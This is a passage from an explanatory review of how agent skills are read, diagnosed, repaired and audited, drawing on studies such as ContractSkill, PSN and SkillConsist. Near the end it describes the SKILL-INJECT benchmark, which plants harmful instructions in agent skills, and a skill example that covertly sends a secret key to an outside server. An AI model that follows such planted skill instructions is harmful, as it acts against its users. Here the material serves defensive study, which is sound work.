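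A high score in the normal game would not have revealed this weakness, and the agent's reliance on the opponent's position would have been much harder to find in a neural network. But earlier work had already shown that Pong agents rely on the opponent, so the researchers knew what to look for. The case shows that an informed reader can confirm a suspicion by reading a short program, but not how often an uninformed reader would notice the problem.

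In a newer study, *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) did ask people to predict actions. They gave 50 participants a decision tree that imitates a neural network playing Ms. Pac-Man. Four questions gave the values of three inputs and asked which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded participants' accuracy and response time, and asked how much they trusted the tree.

The inputs were numbers without names, because a neural network had reduced each screen image to 16 features. The questions use features 2, 4 and 12, which fit a tree in an earlier paper, Qian and Zhao's *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025). The tree printed in *ReShap* starts with feature 13, so the participants apparently worked with the older tree. With the values from one of the questions, a reader of that tree proceeds as follows:

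| Test | Value in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is feature 12 at most 14,173? | 6,893 | Yes |
| Is feature 4 at most 2,305? | 765 | Yes |
| Is feature 2 at most 6,695? | 6,188 | Yes; choose action 7 |

Anyone who can compare two numbers can make this prediction correctly, but the reader still cannot tell whether the agent is chasing food or running from a ghost, or whether action 7 makes sense. In Lipton's terms, the tree is simulatable but not decomposable. Even a perfect score would show only that people can follow the tree. Qian and colleagues list the missing meaning of the features among the limitations of their work.

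The LunarLander trees are different because their inputs are physical quantities. In one example, the tree fires the main engine if the spacecraft is falling, is hardly turning in one direction and is falling faster than a second limit. A reader can follow these tests and judge whether the action is reasonable.

People may also read something other than the program that runs. *ReShap* prints its trees only to a depth of three tests to keep them legible, but its results come from the full trees. The full tree only imitates a network. One LunarLander tree chose the same action as its network in 78% of states, so someone who used it to predict the network would be wrong in the other 22%, even if they read the tree perfectly. A skill program avoids this problem if the agent runs the same code that people read.

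### Readable steps, obscure rules

A simple rule can be hard to see in a program, even one with meaningful names. In a farming simulation, INTERPRETER imitated an expert who applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The resulting program reproduced all the expert's decisions, but it tests differences such as the amount of nitrogen minus the number of days since planting, which has no obvious agricultural meaning. A reader can calculate what the program will do on any given day but may still not recognise the expert's three dates.

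Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, describe programs that schedule jobs on factory machines. Each program chooses among five established rules, such as starting with the job that has the most work remaining. Because people struggle with large programs, Hu and colleagues limit theirs to a depth of four. One of them chooses "most work remaining" if

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

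The five abbreviations are defined in ordinary language. AM, for example, is the share of machines that are available. If all five values are 0.5, the sum is 0.235 and the condition holds. If ST, which measures how evenly the shortest remaining operations are balanced, rises to 0.7, the sum falls to −0.133, so the program evaluates a second formula of the same kind and chooses "least operations remaining" instead.

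The signs show which way each value pushes the decision, so a reader can tell that a higher ST counts against "most work remaining". But few people could predict the switch without a calculator. An author who wants readers to predict a skill's behaviour should prefer conditions that people can judge separately, such as "fewer than half the machines are available", even if the skill performs somewhat worse.

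### What a reader cannot predict

Long programs defeat readers mainly through the number of possible paths. An if-statement that is independent of the others doubles this number, so twenty of them in a row allow

2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths

The number of if-statements in a program is a poor guide to how hard it is to read. Twenty independent if-statements in a row produce about a million paths, and at ten seconds per path, a person would need about 121 days without a break to read them all. Twenty tests arranged in a decision tree produce only 21 paths, because each answer makes some of the other tests irrelevant.

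A reader doesn't always need to follow every path. If each of the twenty branches adds an optional line to a report, the reader can consider them one at a time. The reader has to consider branches together when an early one changes something that a later one uses. Contracts can limit how many combinations the reader has to check. If the author divides the program into four skills with five branches each, a reader can check the 32 paths of each skill against its contract, or 128 paths in total, and then use only the contracts to understand how the skills work together. But a mistake in a contract would carry over into the reader's prediction.

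Names and comments can mislead because the program runs the same whether or not they are accurate. The Pong program returns `"LEFT"` and `"RIGHT"`, although the paddle moves only up and down. For another policy with the same action names, the questionnaire in the 2024 study had to explain that left meant down and right meant up. If a programmer changes `place` so that it leaves a part beside a full tray, but does not update the comment "one more part in the tray", a reader who sees only `fill_tray` will predict the wrong result.

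A call to a neural component is opaque in a different way. In the version of the loop that sorts out damaged parts, the reader can tell from the line `verdict = ask_model(...)` that the answer will be "sound" or "damaged", but not which answer a scratched part will get. With six parts, there are 64 possible sequences of verdicts. Code around a model can still limit the consequences of its answers. If `pick`, `place` and `set_aside` meet their contracts and the tray has room, the reader can predict that every part will end up in the tray or the reject box, whatever the verdicts are.

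A skill's code also doesn't show why a language model chose it. Someone reading `fill_tray` can work out what `fill_tray(2)` does, but not why the agent called it or asked for two parts instead of three. If a planner chose the skill by working backwards from a goal, its chain of conditions contains the reason. A language model bases its choice on the user's request, the skill descriptions and everything else in its context, and the calculation takes place in its weights. The model can give a reason when asked, but Lipton warns that explanations given after the fact often don't show how a model works. If the agent can move the arm only by calling skills from its library, a reader can list the possible next actions, but has to observe the agent to learn which ones it tends to choose.

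## Finding and repairing the fault when a skill fails

After a failure, someone has to work backwards from the bad result to its cause, which programmers call fault localization. They usually start with a trace, a record of which skills and steps ran and the state before and after each one.

Suppose the gripper is empty, the bin holds five parts, the tray already holds three, and someone calls `fill_tray(4)`:

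| Pass | Parts in tray before | `pick()` | `place()` | Parts in tray after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Succeeds | Succeeds | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | Succeeds | Succeeds | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | Succeeds | Succeeds | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | Succeeds | Error: tray full | 6 |

The error appears in `place`, which has the precondition that the tray is not full. On the fourth pass the tray was full. If a skill's preconditions are false when it starts, the fault lies in whatever called it. If they are true but its effects are false at the end, the fault lies in the skill or in something it called. By this rule `place` is not at fault, and the next skill to check is its caller, `fill_tray`. The preconditions of `fill_tray` were true at the start, since the gripper was empty and the bin held enough parts, but the tray gained three parts instead of four. The fault therefore lies in `fill_tray` or in something it called.

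A short calculation gives the missing condition. If the tray holds n parts at the start, it holds n + k − 1 just before the last `place`. That number can be at most five, so

n + k − 1 ≤ 5, or n + k ≤ 6

The contract of `fill_tray` should require at least `k` free places in the tray. With `n = 3` and `k = 4`, `n + k` is 7, so the run was already certain to fail before the arm moved.

There is more than one way to repair the skill, and each affects its callers differently:

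| Repair | What `fill_tray(4)` then does | Consequence for callers |
|---|---|---|
| Require `k` free places and check for them first | Stops before the first `pick` | They must make sure there is room |
| Move only as many parts as fit | Adds three parts and ends normally | They can no longer count on `k` more parts |
| Exchange a full tray for an empty one | Adds three parts to one tray and one to the next | They must handle two trays |

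The trace is not enough to determine which repair is right, because that depends on what the skill is for. The first repair changes the least, since it leaves the loop and the stated effect as they are.

### Checking every step of a web skill

Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ContractSkill*, automate diagnosis and repair for skills that operate websites. A language model first drafts a skill in prose. Their system converts the draft into what they call an artifact, a structured record with a goal, preconditions, an ordered list of steps, postconditions, recovery rules and checks for when to stop. Each step names a page element, an action, the action's arguments and the conditions that must hold afterwards. A step that enters a quantity could look like this:

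```
selector:        text box labelled "Quantity"
action:          type
args:            "2"
post_assertion:  the box contains "2"
```

During a run, a program called the verifier checks the steps against the page's address, text, structure and form values. It doesn't ask a language model for its opinion. When a run fails, the verifier returns the number of the failed step, an error code and the relevant piece of the trace. Four of the five codes have a matching type of patch:

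| Error code | Meaning | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| `NOT_FOUND` | No valid page element matches the selector | Replace or widen the selector |
| `WRONG_STATE` | The page violates a precondition of the step | Add the missing precondition |
| `ASSERT_FAIL` | The action ran, but its expected result is missing | Add a postcondition |
| `INPUT_INVALID` | The page does not accept the arguments | Correct the arguments |
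| `LOOP_TIMEOUT` | The agent repeats useless actions or runs out of steps | None specified |

The fifth type of patch adds a recovery action, such as closing a pop-up or reloading the page.

Each round usually makes one to three patches. The system then runs the patched skill s and calculates a score:

J(s) = Succ(s) − λ · Cost(s) − γ · Edit(s, s₀)

A skill's score is Succ − λ·Cost − γ·Edit, where Succ is its success rate, Cost measures its actions or tool calls, and Edit measures how far it has moved from the original draft s₀. The weights λ and γ set how much cost and editing count. The system accepts a patch only if the score rises. With illustrative weights of λ = 0.01 per action and γ = 0.02 per edit, an unedited skill that succeeds in four of ten runs with three actions scores 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37. If a one-edit patch raises this to six of ten runs with four actions, the score becomes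 0.60 − 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.54, and the system accepts the patch. Because the score is an overall figure, a patch that fixes three runs and breaks one can also pass.

In the tray example, such a verifier would report `WRONG_STATE` at the fourth `place` and suggest adding a precondition there. A precondition is the right type of repair, but `place` already has this one and `fill_tray` lacks it. A person or another program still has to add the condition at the start of `fill_tray`.

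In one of the paper's examples, a skill found the right post but stopped there. The system added the missing steps, a click and an answer, and left the rest of the skill unchanged. The paper doesn't describe any of the five patch types as adding ordinary steps, so the repairs seem to go somewhat beyond the list, unless these steps count as recovery actions.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that require an agent to interpret both images and text. With the model GLM-4.6V, the agent completed 28.1% of tasks using repaired skills, 12.5% using no skill and 9.4% using unrepaired skills. With Qwen3.5-Plus, the rates were 37.5%, 28.1% and 10.9%, in the same order. Unrepaired skills did worst because they committed the agent to a bad procedure early and left it little chance to explore.

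It is unclear how many runs these percentages represent. Lu and colleagues report 300 evaluations, but 12.5% of 300 is 37.5, which isn't a whole number of successes. The smallest number of runs that fits all six rates is 64, which the paper never mentions. If each rate is based on 64 runs, GLM-4.6V succeeded 18 times with repaired skills and 8 times without a skill. For Qwen3.5-Plus, the counts would be 24 and 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

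The experiments on MiniWoB, a collection of small web exercises, say more about why repair helps. They used 20 types of task with 10 instances each:

| Version | GLM-4.6V | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 61.5% | 56.5% |
| Skill without repair | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Free rewriting of the prose after a failure | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| Contract repair without fault localization | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Contract repair with unrestricted edits | 68.5% | 70.5% |
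| Full system | 77.5% | 81.0% |

With GLM-4.6V, repairing a skill without locating the fault did slightly worse than not repairing it. Qwen3.5-Plus gained 9.5 points from contract repair without fault localization and another 11 from the full system. The chance to revise a skill after a failure can't explain the whole gain, because the version that rewrote the prose had that chance too. But the improvement came mostly from a few tasks, including two logins and a menu. On a task with a collapsible section, the agent did better without any skill.

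Lu and colleagues also gave each model the skills that the other had repaired. On VisualWebArena, these skills succeeded in 80.4% of cases, against 32.6% for the skills the receiving model had written itself. Both figures are much higher than in the main experiment because Lu and colleagues chose tasks that at least one of the models could already solve. The comparison still shows that a skill repaired by one model can be useful to another.

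### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*, object that ContractSkill needs a skill with clearly separated steps and a suitable verifier, and many skills have neither. Their own system, SkillMorph, runs each task several times and looks for actions that occur more often in failed runs than in successful ones. An action that caused an error counts as evidence of a fault even if the agent later recovered and the run succeeded. To find the guidance that led to the suspicious action, a language model then searches the files the agent had read.

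In one example, an agent loaded a document through one connection to a temporary database and searched for it through another. Each connection had its own private database, so the search found nothing. SkillMorph traced the mistake to a reference file that had no rule about sharing a connection, and added that rule. On a software engineering benchmark, its revisions raised the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts by 30% relative to the original skills. A team that develops AI operators, the low-level routines that carry out a neural network's calculations, accepted six of SkillMorph's revisions.

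A trace for a skill program should record the values of predicates as well as the names of the calls. For example, `fill_tray(2)` attempts the same four actions (pick, place, pick, place) whether the tray starts with no parts or with five. The runs differ only in their states, so comparing actions would not find the fault. With the predicate values, a person or a program can find that the failures all began with too few free places.

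### Passing blame down and edits up

When skills call one another, the fault may be several calls away from the error. Shi and colleagues deal with this in their Minecraft system, Programmatic Skill Networks (PSN). Its traces list every skill that ran, the state before and after it, and whether it succeeded. After a failure, PSN works in two phases:

1. Blame moves down the calls. A language model examines the skill that failed, proposes a change to it and writes feedback for any subskill that may share the blame. It then examines those subskills in the same way. PSN changes no code in this phase, and skills that did not run receive no blame.
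2. Edits move up. PSN edits the lowest skills first and reports each change to the skills that call them, so that a caller's edit can take the new version into account.

For example, `ensureRawIronAndFuel` called `ensureFuel` and then continued without enough fuel, because `ensureFuel` stopped after its first successful source even if that yielded too little. PSN changed `ensureFuel` to keep collecting until it had the required amount and to raise an error if it fell short. It also changed `ensureRawIronAndFuel` to count the fuel after the call.

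Another of PSN's repairs closely resembles the tray example. A skill that takes items out of a chest failed with the message "destination full" because it never checked how much room the player had. The repaired skill takes the smallest of three numbers: the number requested, the number in the chest and the number the player has room for. This prevents the error, but a caller that asks for ten items may now get six. Unless the skill reports the shortfall or its contract changes, the caller will still expect ten and may fail instead.

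PSN relies on a language model to decide which skill caused a failure. The model gives each proposed change an urgency between 0 and 1 and each suspected subskill a share of the responsibility, but these numbers are only the model's estimates. Using fixed rules for some common patterns speeds up the process. The model can still blame a working skill, which PSN may then edit. Since the trace contains the states before and after each call, a system could check the model's diagnosis against the contracts, as long as the contracts are complete.

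To protect skills that usually work, PSN doesn't carry out every proposed edit. It gives each skill a value V, which is its estimated success rate minus a deduction for uncertainty that shrinks with experience. The probability of an update is

P = 0.9 · σ(5(0.6 − V)) + 0.1, with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

PSN is less likely to apply a proposed edit to a skill that is already reliable. The probability is 0.89 for an unreliable skill with V = 0.2, 0.26 for a reliable one with V = 0.9, and 0.21 even for a skill with V = 1. Without this reduction, failures elsewhere led to repeated changes in skills that already worked, and the overall success rate was lower.

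The brake also delays the repair of rare faults. If the tray is nearly always empty when `fill_tray` starts, the skill will have a high V. At V = 0.9, it would fail about four times on average before PSN repaired it, even if the model identified the right skill as faulty each time.

After successful runs, PSN also reorganises its code. It might replace `mineOakLogs` and `mineBirchLogs` with a general `mineLogs` that takes the type of tree as a parameter. It then checks performance on three recent tasks that involve the affected skills and undoes the change if the success rate has dropped by more than 20%. One additional failure among the three triggers the rollback, but a new fault that affects one task in ten would not show up in any of them about 73% of the time. Shi and colleagues describe the rollback only for reorganisation, not for ordinary repairs.

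In Minecraft, PSN obtained diamond tools in all three runs, after 51 attempts on average. Voyager, using the same model (GPT-5-mini), obtained none in three runs. It adds new functions to its library but has no comparable way to trace a failure to the function that caused it. PSN without its optimizer, the component that repairs skills, also obtained no diamond tools. The three systems' results were much closer on wooden, stone and iron tools, which suggests that repair matters most when a task depends on many earlier skills.

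Three runs per system is a very small sample. If two systems are equally good and three of their six runs succeed, one system will have all three successes one time in ten. Removing the optimizer also removes all repair, so the experiment shows that repair helps but not that passing blame down the calls works better than a simpler method.

### When a repair breaks something else

A repair to one skill is safe for all its callers if the new version requires no more than the old one and guarantees no less. Suppose a programmer removes the "tray full" error by making `place` put the part back in the bin and end normally. `fill_tray(4)` then finishes without an error, although the tray has gained only three parts. The new `place` guarantees less, and the failure is harder to find. PSN made the opposite repair to a skill for collecting flint, adding an explicit error in place of a fallback that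 hid failures.

Adding the missing precondition to `fill_tray` also affects its callers. A skill that checks only the gripper and the bin before calling `fill_tray(4)` no longer satisfies the contract. The repair hasn't made that skill worse, since it would have failed with a nearly full tray anyway, but someone has to add the missing check. A planner that works backwards from a goal doesn't need to be edited, because it reads the new condition from the contract.

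A learned skill can cause failures even when its contract hasn't changed. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) swapped learned modules in a simulated task where two robot arms fit a peg into a hole. One module succeeded 88% of the time when tested alone, and the others at most 32%. Including that module changed the success rate of the whole sequence by up to 52 percentage points.

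Retesting every sequence after every change takes a lot of work, so Qin and colleagues looked for an easier way to decide whether to accept a new module. Comparing the old and new modules on their own gave the right answer for 75% of 48 updates, as often as retesting whole sequences. The best method retested a sequence only when the two modules had similar scores. It was right 81% of the time and needed half as many full tests. Full retesting was right only 75% of the time partly because it allowed drops of up to five points, which the reference answers counted as failures.

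After a skill written as code is edited, the first tests to repeat are its own and those of everything that calls it, which can be found by tracing the calls. But one skill can also affect another through the state it leaves behind. If a new `place` puts parts down at a slight angle, `load_conveyor` may jam even though it never calls `place`.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SYNAPSE*, found a similar effect in a prose skill for answering questions about documents. One instruction told the agent to leave out units, so it answered "41,809.82" when the document gave the amount in crores, units of ten million. Their system changed the instruction to keep a unit printed as part of the value. It then reran the tests that had used this instruction, along with those that had used closely connected ones. One of the latter, about an amount written out on a receipt, had passed before but now failed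 because the answer contained an extra comma. The agent had not reported using the edited instruction in that test, so a search based only on reported use would have missed it.

SYNAPSE still accepted the change, because the new skill passed more validation tests overall. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), a system for questions about company filings, is stricter. It keeps a protected set of cases that the agent already answers correctly and rejects any revision that makes the agent get one of them wrong. The strict rule is better when a single failure would be serious, but it can block useful repairs if the agent's answers vary by chance.

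An average success rate can hide the tasks that a skill library causes an agent to fail. If a library lets an agent newly solve 20 of 100 tasks but makes it fail 12 that it used to solve, the success rate rises by only 8 points. *The Regression Tax* (2026) therefore counts gains and losses separately, over 5,832 runs on office tasks.

A revised contract needs testing too, since a new check may reject good runs. *Skill-V* replays recorded runs, treats a pass on the checks as a prediction that the task succeeded, and counts how often the old and new checks are wrong. When an essential executable check changes, the new version must do better on at least one measure of these errors.

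Repeating a failure on a physical robot takes work. After the failed `fill_tray(4)`, the gripper still holds the fourth part, so calling the skill again would violate its first precondition. Someone first has to return that part and the three in the tray to the bin. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of programs that agents write for robots, warns that a reset which restores only convenient states leaves out the states where a program most needs testing. A machine that empties the tray before every trial would have this problem.

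The survey also reports an experiment that measured how much resets help. GPT-6 Astra, writing programs for simulated robots, succeeded on 28% of tasks when it had only the robot's sensors. It succeeded on 45% when it also had access to the exact state of every object, on 53% when it instead had unlimited resets with saved states, and on 68% when it had both. A real workshop can only approximate a simulator's ability to return to the moment before a failure.

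### Keeping a library in working order

Some defects do no harm until an agent combines the skill with others. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, search a whole library for such defects before an agent uses it. They record five things about each skill: its precondition, its operation, what it produces, a validator that checks the product, and its known ways of failing. Links between skills show which ones supply what others need and which ones do the same job. Their system then takes five measurements:

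| What it measures | Evidence of a problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Few recent calls used the skill successfully | Remove it if a duplicate exists |
| Redundancy | Other skills have the same interface | Merge them |
| Compatibility | The output has the wrong type for the next skill | Insert a conversion step |
| Failure rate | Many recorded runs failed | Repair the skill |
| Missing check | The validator field is empty | Add a validator |

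An empty validator field is easy to find but harder to fill. The released version copies a validator from a skill with the same text, if one exists. It finds duplicates by calculating a hash for each skill, a short code that is the same for identical texts. Checking 2,000 skills takes less than a second, but the system can miss skills that do the same job in different words. For example, `mineOakLogs` and `mineBirchLogs` would get different hashes, although one general function could replace both.

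SkillOps also passes risk along the links, because a sound skill can fail when it receives a bad input. The risk of a skill s after one update is

R(s) = (1 − α) · (its own risk) + α · (the highest risk among its suppliers)

With α = 0.5, a skill's risk rises from 0.1 to 0.5 if it depends on a skill with a risk of 0.9, which may be enough for the system to add a check. In the experiments, this feature made almost no difference to success, and Song and colleagues explain that their planner does not yet use the validators when it chooses skills.

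None of these measurements would find the fault in `fill_tray` before it caused a failure. The skill has a precondition and a way to check its effect, so no field is empty. Only its failure rate could reveal a problem, and only if the tray was often nearly full.

Seven existing agents improved their success rates by 0 to 2.9 percentage points when given a library that SkillOps had cleaned. The tests used 200 skills and 185 household tasks from ALFWorld. Song and colleagues' own planner reached 79.5%, and the next-best system reached 70.6%, but in a separate check an ordinary language-model planner given the same details of each task also reached 79.5%. A plan counted as a success only if it exactly matched a reference sequence, so these figures don't show how often an agent would complete the tasks.

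The choice of skill library makes the SkillOps results harder to interpret. The skills came from SkillsBench, which covers professional work such as spreadsheets, and it is unclear how repairing them would help with household tasks. In the larger libraries, up to half the skills were copies that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by deleting a validator. Copying the validator back from the original is much easier than writing one for a skill that never had one. SkillOps is therefore more useful as a list of things to inspect than as evidence of how much inspection improves an agent.

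A skill can also stop working without being edited, because a website, a software package or a setting has changed. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a broken precondition. Its system, SkillGuard, separates values that a skill depends on, such as the version of a package it installs, from values that it only mentions, such as a version number in a comment. Simple monitors that checked both kinds of value raised false alarms in 40% of the cases where nothing relevant had changed. SkillGuard raised none in 599 cases.

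SkillGuard also misses many real changes. Of 49 skills in use, 22 had become outdated, and SkillGuard flagged 12 of them. It flagged two others that first looked like false alarms but turned out to be outdated.

Fan and colleagues then tested how much a precise diagnosis helps with repair. When they told a language model only that a skill was out of date, it repaired 10% of the skills in one attempt. When they named the violated condition, it repaired 78%. With a plain description of what had changed, it repaired 60%, and the sample was too small to show that naming the condition works better. They counted a repair as successful if the new value had replaced the old one in the skill's text, which doesn't guarantee that the skill works. All three repairs for a changed login method failed, because such a change requires a new procedure, not just a new value.

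The maintainer also has to leave the valid parts of a skill alone. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) tests this with 105 software updates, asking agents to remove the lines that an update has made obsolete and keep the rest. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found, however, that most of the software engineering skills on the marketplace ClawHub had never been updated after their first release.

When a skill changes, its maintainer should keep the earlier version. The system in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) stores every version but runs only the newest. If a repair causes a new failure, people can replay earlier runs with the code that produced them to find which change introduced the fault.

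## Comparing what a skill says with what its code does

Someone who repairs a skill's code may forget to update its documentation. A careful reader can find the mismatch by comparing the two, but public marketplaces hold tens of thousands of skills, so researchers have built tools that automate the comparison, mostly for Agent Skill packages.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillConsist*, compare a skill's declaration, meaning what it offers to an agent, with its implementation, meaning what happens when the agent uses it. They define three kinds of mismatch:

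- **Unimplemented:** the declaration promises behaviour that the implementation lacks.
- **Undeclared:** the implementation does something that the declaration doesn't cover.
- **Conflict:** both cover the same behaviour but disagree about it, for example when the documentation gives JSON as the default output format and the code writes CSV.

BenchFlow's *d3-visualization*, a SkillsBench skill for drawing charts with the JavaScript library D3, has several mismatches between its instructions and its code. Its SKILL.md contains "non-negotiable" rules for making the output deterministic, or identical on every run with the same data. They require the agent to sort the data before drawing. For diagrams that need a force layout, in which simulated forces push and pull the points into place, the agent must also fix the starting positions, run an exact number of steps and then stop.

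In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from SkillGuard's, checked these rules against the skill's example code. The code doesn't sort the values, so their order can depend on the order of the rows in the data file. It also doesn't fix the starting conditions of the force layout or enforce the number of steps. The code therefore does not guarantee the deterministic layout that the documentation describes.

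The charts may still come out the same. According to D3's documentation, *Force simulations*, the library places the points in a fixed pattern by default, uses random numbers from a generator with a fixed seed, and stops after 300 steps. Drawing the same file twice with the same version of D3 will therefore probably produce no visible difference. The layout could change if the rows arrive in a different order, which the sorting rule should prevent.

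The skill's description also says it uses version 6 of D3, but the instructions below it set version 7.9.0 as the default. Whichever version the code loads will conflict with at least one of these statements. The skill would also have undeclared behaviour if, for example, its script uploaded every chart to a server.

A description can leave out details without being wrong. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that offers to read local files and produce a report. If its code writes the report to `output/report.json`, the description is just less detailed than the code. But if a description mentions only reading and analysing files, and the code also sends a secret access key to an outside server, the code goes beyond what the user agreed to. Among 4,556 skills with code, human reviewers found undeclared security-relevant behaviour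 in 9.4%, and descriptions that were just less detailed than the code in 24.3%.

### How SkillConsist compares the two sides

A simple way to compare a declaration with an implementation is to list the capabilities on each side. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, use 29 capabilities, such as reading files and using the network. If D is the set of declared capabilities and A the set of actual ones, then

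undeclared = A \ D, and declared but unused = D \ A

where A \ D means everything in A that is not in D. This comparison can't find a disagreement about the default output format, because "write a file" appears in both sets.

SkillConsist, the system of Meng and colleagues, compares behaviour in more detail:

1. A language model decides whether each passage belongs to the declaration, the implementation or both. The type of file doesn't settle this. An instruction in SKILL.md to run a script and upload its result is part of the implementation, because the agent will carry it out. An example command may be part of the declaration, because it tells the agent that an option exists.
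2. The model turns the passages into behaviour records. Each record gives a condition, the object affected, the effect and the place in the package where the information came from. Program analysis and controlled test runs add more records for the implementation.
3. The system builds one graph for the declaration and another for the implementation. It links two records if, for example, the result of one is an input to the other.
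4. It aligns the graphs in both directions. Starting from a declared behaviour, it looks for code that carries it out, and starting from an implemented behaviour, it looks for a declaration that covers it.
5. It compares the conditions and effects of the behaviours that it has matched.

For the force layout, the records could look like this:

| Side | Condition | Object | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
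| Declaration | The chart needs a force layout | Layout | Runs exactly N steps and stops | Rules in SKILL.md |
| Implementation | The agent runs the example code | Layout | Runs until D3 stops by default | Example script |

A short declaration can correspond to many steps of code. "Synchronise email", for example, may involve connecting to a server, downloading messages and saving them. SkillConsist therefore follows the links in the graphs from a matching record until it has found all the conditions, inputs and results of the declared behaviour. When Meng and colleagues limited each implemented behaviour to a single record, the system located 29% of the mismatches in public skills, down from 56%.

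If the evidence is incomplete, SkillConsist marks the comparison as "unknown" and reports no mismatch. In the example with JSON and CSV, it reports a conflict only if it can establish that the code sets CSV as the default and then uses it. It reports that something is missing only after searching every place where the behaviour could be. Without this last requirement, reported mismatches rose from 858 to 5,792, of which 5,039 were false.

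This caution also means that SkillConsist can miss mismatches, so it doesn't prove that a package's code stays within its declared limits.

One of its rules covers the original fault in `fill_tray`. An implementation supports a declared condition only if it adds no precondition that rules out a use the declaration allows. `place` adds such a precondition, because it needs free space that the original contract didn't require. To find this fault, a tool would have to work out how many free positions the whole loop needs. If it couldn't, it should report "unknown".

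### What the accuracy figures mean

Meng and colleagues tested SkillConsist on 633 packages. Two reviewers labelled each package independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The reviewers found at least one mismatch in 319 packages. Of the packages SkillConsist flagged, 86.85% had a mismatch (precision), and it flagged 89.03% of the packages that had one (recall).

It was less accurate at locating the mismatches. About a third of its reports were wrong, and it found 257 of the 442 mismatches that the reviewers had marked. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, was

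2 × 0.6760 × 0.5814 / (0.6760 + 0.5814) ≈ 62.52%

The same language model did much worse when it just read all the files, with F1 scores for locating mismatches of 18% on the packages from an attack benchmark and 13% on the rest. SkillConsist improves on this, but someone still has to check each report before editing the skill.

Precision also depends on how common mismatches are. A recall of 89.03% means that SkillConsist correctly flagged 284 of the 319 packages with a mismatch. For a precision of 86.85%, it must also have wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 consistent packages, or about 13.7%. If π is the share of packages that have a mismatch, the precision is

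0.890π / (0.890π + 0.137(1 − π))

The table applies this formula to 1,000 packages:

| Packages with a mismatch | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 579 | 48 | 92% |
| 50%, as in the test | 445 | 68 | 87% |
| 10% | 89 | 123 | 42% |

If only 10% of packages had a mismatch, most of the tool's alarms would be false, even if its error rates stayed the same. To reach 80% precision in that case, it would have to reduce the share of consistent packages it wrongly flags from 13.7% to about 2.5%.

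Both 10% and 65% are realistic rates, depending on what counts as a mismatch. Fan and colleagues used a broad definition and found at least one mismatch in 67.4% of skills from GitHub and 64.4% of those from SkillsBench. The 9.4% reported by He and colleagues covers only undeclared behaviour relevant to security. The calculation is a rough guide for such a narrow definition, since SkillConsist may be better or worse at finding that kind of mismatch than mismatches in general.

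A tool built for the narrow question can do much better on it. SkillScope, developed by He and colleagues, wrongly flagged only 74 of 4,128 skills (1.8%), and its precision was 84.8% even though few skills had the problem. But when Meng and colleagues adapted SkillScope to their test, it flagged only 7 of the 319 packages with a mismatch. Only 41 of the 442 mismatches in that test were undeclared behaviour, and SkillScope doesn't check for the other kinds.

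The choice of test packages also raised SkillConsist's overall recall. Of the 633 packages, 500 were the most downloaded skills on the marketplace ClawHub. The other 133 came from *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), an attack benchmark that plants harmful instructions in ordinary skills to test whether agents follow them. SkillConsist flagged 98% of the mismatched packages from *SKILL-INJECT*, compared with 87% of those from ClawHub. It also wrongly flagged 14.5% of the consistent ClawHub packages. At the ClawHub rates, if one package in ten had a mismatch, about 40% of the packages it flagged would actually have one.

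Leaving out the attack packages therefore changes the estimates only slightly, but including them makes the test look larger than it is. Schmotz and colleagues built their benchmark from 23 different skills, so many of the 133 packages are probably variants of one another. A tool that interprets one skill correctly will probably interpret several of its variants correctly too.

The attack packages also show that a skill can be dangerous even when its declaration matches its implementation, because it can openly tell the agent to do something harmful. Meng and colleagues count 84 of the 133 packages as malicious, but their reviewers found mismatches in only 60, so at least 24 malicious packages had no mismatch.

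Most mismatches are probably mistakes. Wu and colleagues found a difference between declared and actual capabilities in 80% of 49,943 skills. Of the differences they classified, they attributed 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to malicious intent. Fixed rules and a language model assigned these labels, and the study's human reviewers did not check them, so the split is only an estimate.

### When a mismatch causes a failure

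Fan and colleagues studied how much mismatches matter when an agent uses a skill. They ran an automatic checker on 575 skills, 488 from GitHub and 87 from SkillsBench, and confirmed 1,182 mismatches by hand. About a third of these were between documentation and code. The rest were contradictions within the documentation or false assumptions about the skill's environment, such as the version of a package.

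The count includes almost no undeclared behaviour, which Fan and colleagues consider usually harmless. Wu and colleagues consider it the main risk, because a skill that silently reads passwords is worse than one that lacks a promised feature. The two teams have different harms in mind. An undeclared action may not stop the agent from finishing its task, but it can still do something the user never approved.

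For the experiment, Fan and colleagues built 49 tasks from the GitHub skills. Each task targeted one known mismatch, and the most direct solution used the faulty part of the skill. Three models attempted each task with no skill, with the original skill, and with a version that had only that mismatch repaired. Each model had three attempts per version. A program checked the result, and the score was the share of checks that passed.

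| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no skill | 0.534 | 0.498 | 0.689 |
| Score with the original skill | 0.741 | 0.707 | 0.870 |
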